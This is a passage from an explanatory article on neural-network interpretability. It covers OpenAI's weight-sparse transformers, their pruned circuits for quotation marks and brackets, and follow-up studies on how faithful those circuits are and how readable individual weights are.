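| Churn | 0.735 | 0.751 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
| Credit | 0.645 | 0.693 | 0.700 | 0.716 |
| Spam | 0.915 | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.957 |
| Forest cover | 0.844 | 0.870 | 0.878 | 0.942 |
| Gestures | 0.448 | 0.632 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Cars | 0.932 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.974 |

XNNTab matched its counterpart without the added structure on every dataset, so the structure did not measurably reduce performance. XGBoost still beat both on six of the seven datasets, and the comparison did not include an explainable boosting machine or optimal trees.

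The weighted sum is exact, but the rules that name its features are approximate. One feature in the income data has the rule "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week", which describes only 24% of the records that strongly activate it. Other rules cover up to 82%, and some features have no rule but still affect predictions. The rules are therefore post-hoc explanations of the terms in a readable sum. The sum can also be long, averaging about 3 active features per prediction on the spam data, 29 on the income data and 115 on forest cover.

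### Forcing most weights to zero

Concept layers make only the end of a network readable. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole computation easier to follow by training transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated tasks.

The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and learn to predict the next token of Python code. After each training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping two of the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 leaves 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough. Training starts with all the weights, and the program keeps fewer of them over roughly the first half of the run. The sparsest models keep about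 1 in 1,000 weights.

The researchers also set about three quarters of the activations, the values passing through the network, to zero at each point. They added a full table of how often one token follows another, so that the few remaining weights do not have to store common pairs. The table is large but easy to read.

### Finding a circuit

To see whether the sparse models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small coding tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the job:

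1. They gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the vector that the layers share.
2. They fixed each node that was switched off at its average value over the training data.
3. They trained the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so they used a smooth curve in its place when calculating updates.
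4. They adjusted the number of nodes until the loss reached a target, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.
5. They counted the edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes.

The researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that had similar pretraining loss, meaning both were about equally good at predicting code in general. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller on average. As a further check, the researchers removed only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

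The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a reader can follow it from start to finish. Two neurons in the first layer respond to an opening quotation mark. One detects the mark and is positive for either kind. The other records the type and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, a later attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output, which raises the probability of the matching mark. A heat map would show only where the head attended, while the circuit also shows what it copied and how that affected the output.

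The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. Other circuits are more entangled. One determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and its six main channels have 283 connections.

The bracket circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give 0.02, which might be too weak to trigger the double bracket. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the unpruned model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. An explanation that correctly predicts new errors in the unpruned model is much better evidence of faithfulness than a small circuit alone.

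### The frontier between capability and readability

For a network of fixed size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions of code worse. Each setting gives one point on a frontier, the curve of the smallest circuits available at each level of performance. Training longer did not generally improve the frontier, because it improved predictions but usually made circuits larger.

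Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its circuits. Doubling the width doubles the number of neurons, so each neuron has about half as many nonzero weights and is less likely to mix several functions. It also quadruples the number of possible connections, which allows more choice about where to place the nonzero weights. The wider network can still represent everything the narrower one could.

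Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not fill those blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on full blocks but only about 60 trillion on other work. Better software could narrow the difference, but Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They have also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping circuits readable. A forum post about the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes the need to train special models as a drawback the team accepted to get clean circuits.

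One way around this drawback is to use a small sparse model to study an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained pairs of models together with "bridges", which translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to resemble its signal for a single one, and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect, and both experiments used models with only four layers.

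### Whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit can reproduce the right answers without matching the original computation. Fixing nodes at their average values tests whether their variation matters, but the averages still enter the calculation. A stricter test replaces the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes with values taken from other texts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass this test.

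Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with mixed results on the third. But the pruning method could also find circuits for behaviour that the model did not have. In one nonsense task, the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, while the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.

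Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names have the same gender, a circuit that relies on the second name is always wrong. The original model was right 81% of the time on such sentences, so it was not relying on the second name. Yet many of the 77 circuits that passed the accuracy target were almost always wrong on them.

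Drori says these results are more of a problem for pruning than for sparse training. They also don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of to their average values. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have been more faithful, even if that meant using about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. If so, part of the circuits' apparent simplicity came from the pruning method. The bracket circuit has better support than most because predictions based on it held in the complete model.

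### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for a description of each weight that would hold across all kinds of text, without pruning. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short Python conditions describing those places. They tested each condition by restoring the weight only where the condition was true, then only where it was false.

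For example, removing one weight from OpenAI's model raised the loss by 0.0004. Restoring it only at the words "import" and "from" undid all of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else undid none. To count as interpretable, a weight needed a condition such that restoring the weight only where the condition held undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25%. The condition also had to be false at least half the time, which ruled out descriptions that covered almost everything. The percentages below are shares of the sampled nonzero weights.

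| Model | Passed on the text used to write the condition | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the most closely matched, since they share an architecture and training data, and the sparse one had over six times as many reliably interpretable weights as the other. Plausible descriptions can easily mislead. On the original text (first column), 12.0% of Pythia's weights seemed to have a clear role, but almost none of those descriptions proved reliable. Using a different language model to write the conditions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models.

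In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed the strictest test. The conditions mostly covered one token and its neighbours, so a weight with a simple role would still count as uninterpretable if it mattered only in a wider context, such as inside an open string. This may explain some of the 85% of nonzero weights in OpenAI's model that still lacked a reliable description.
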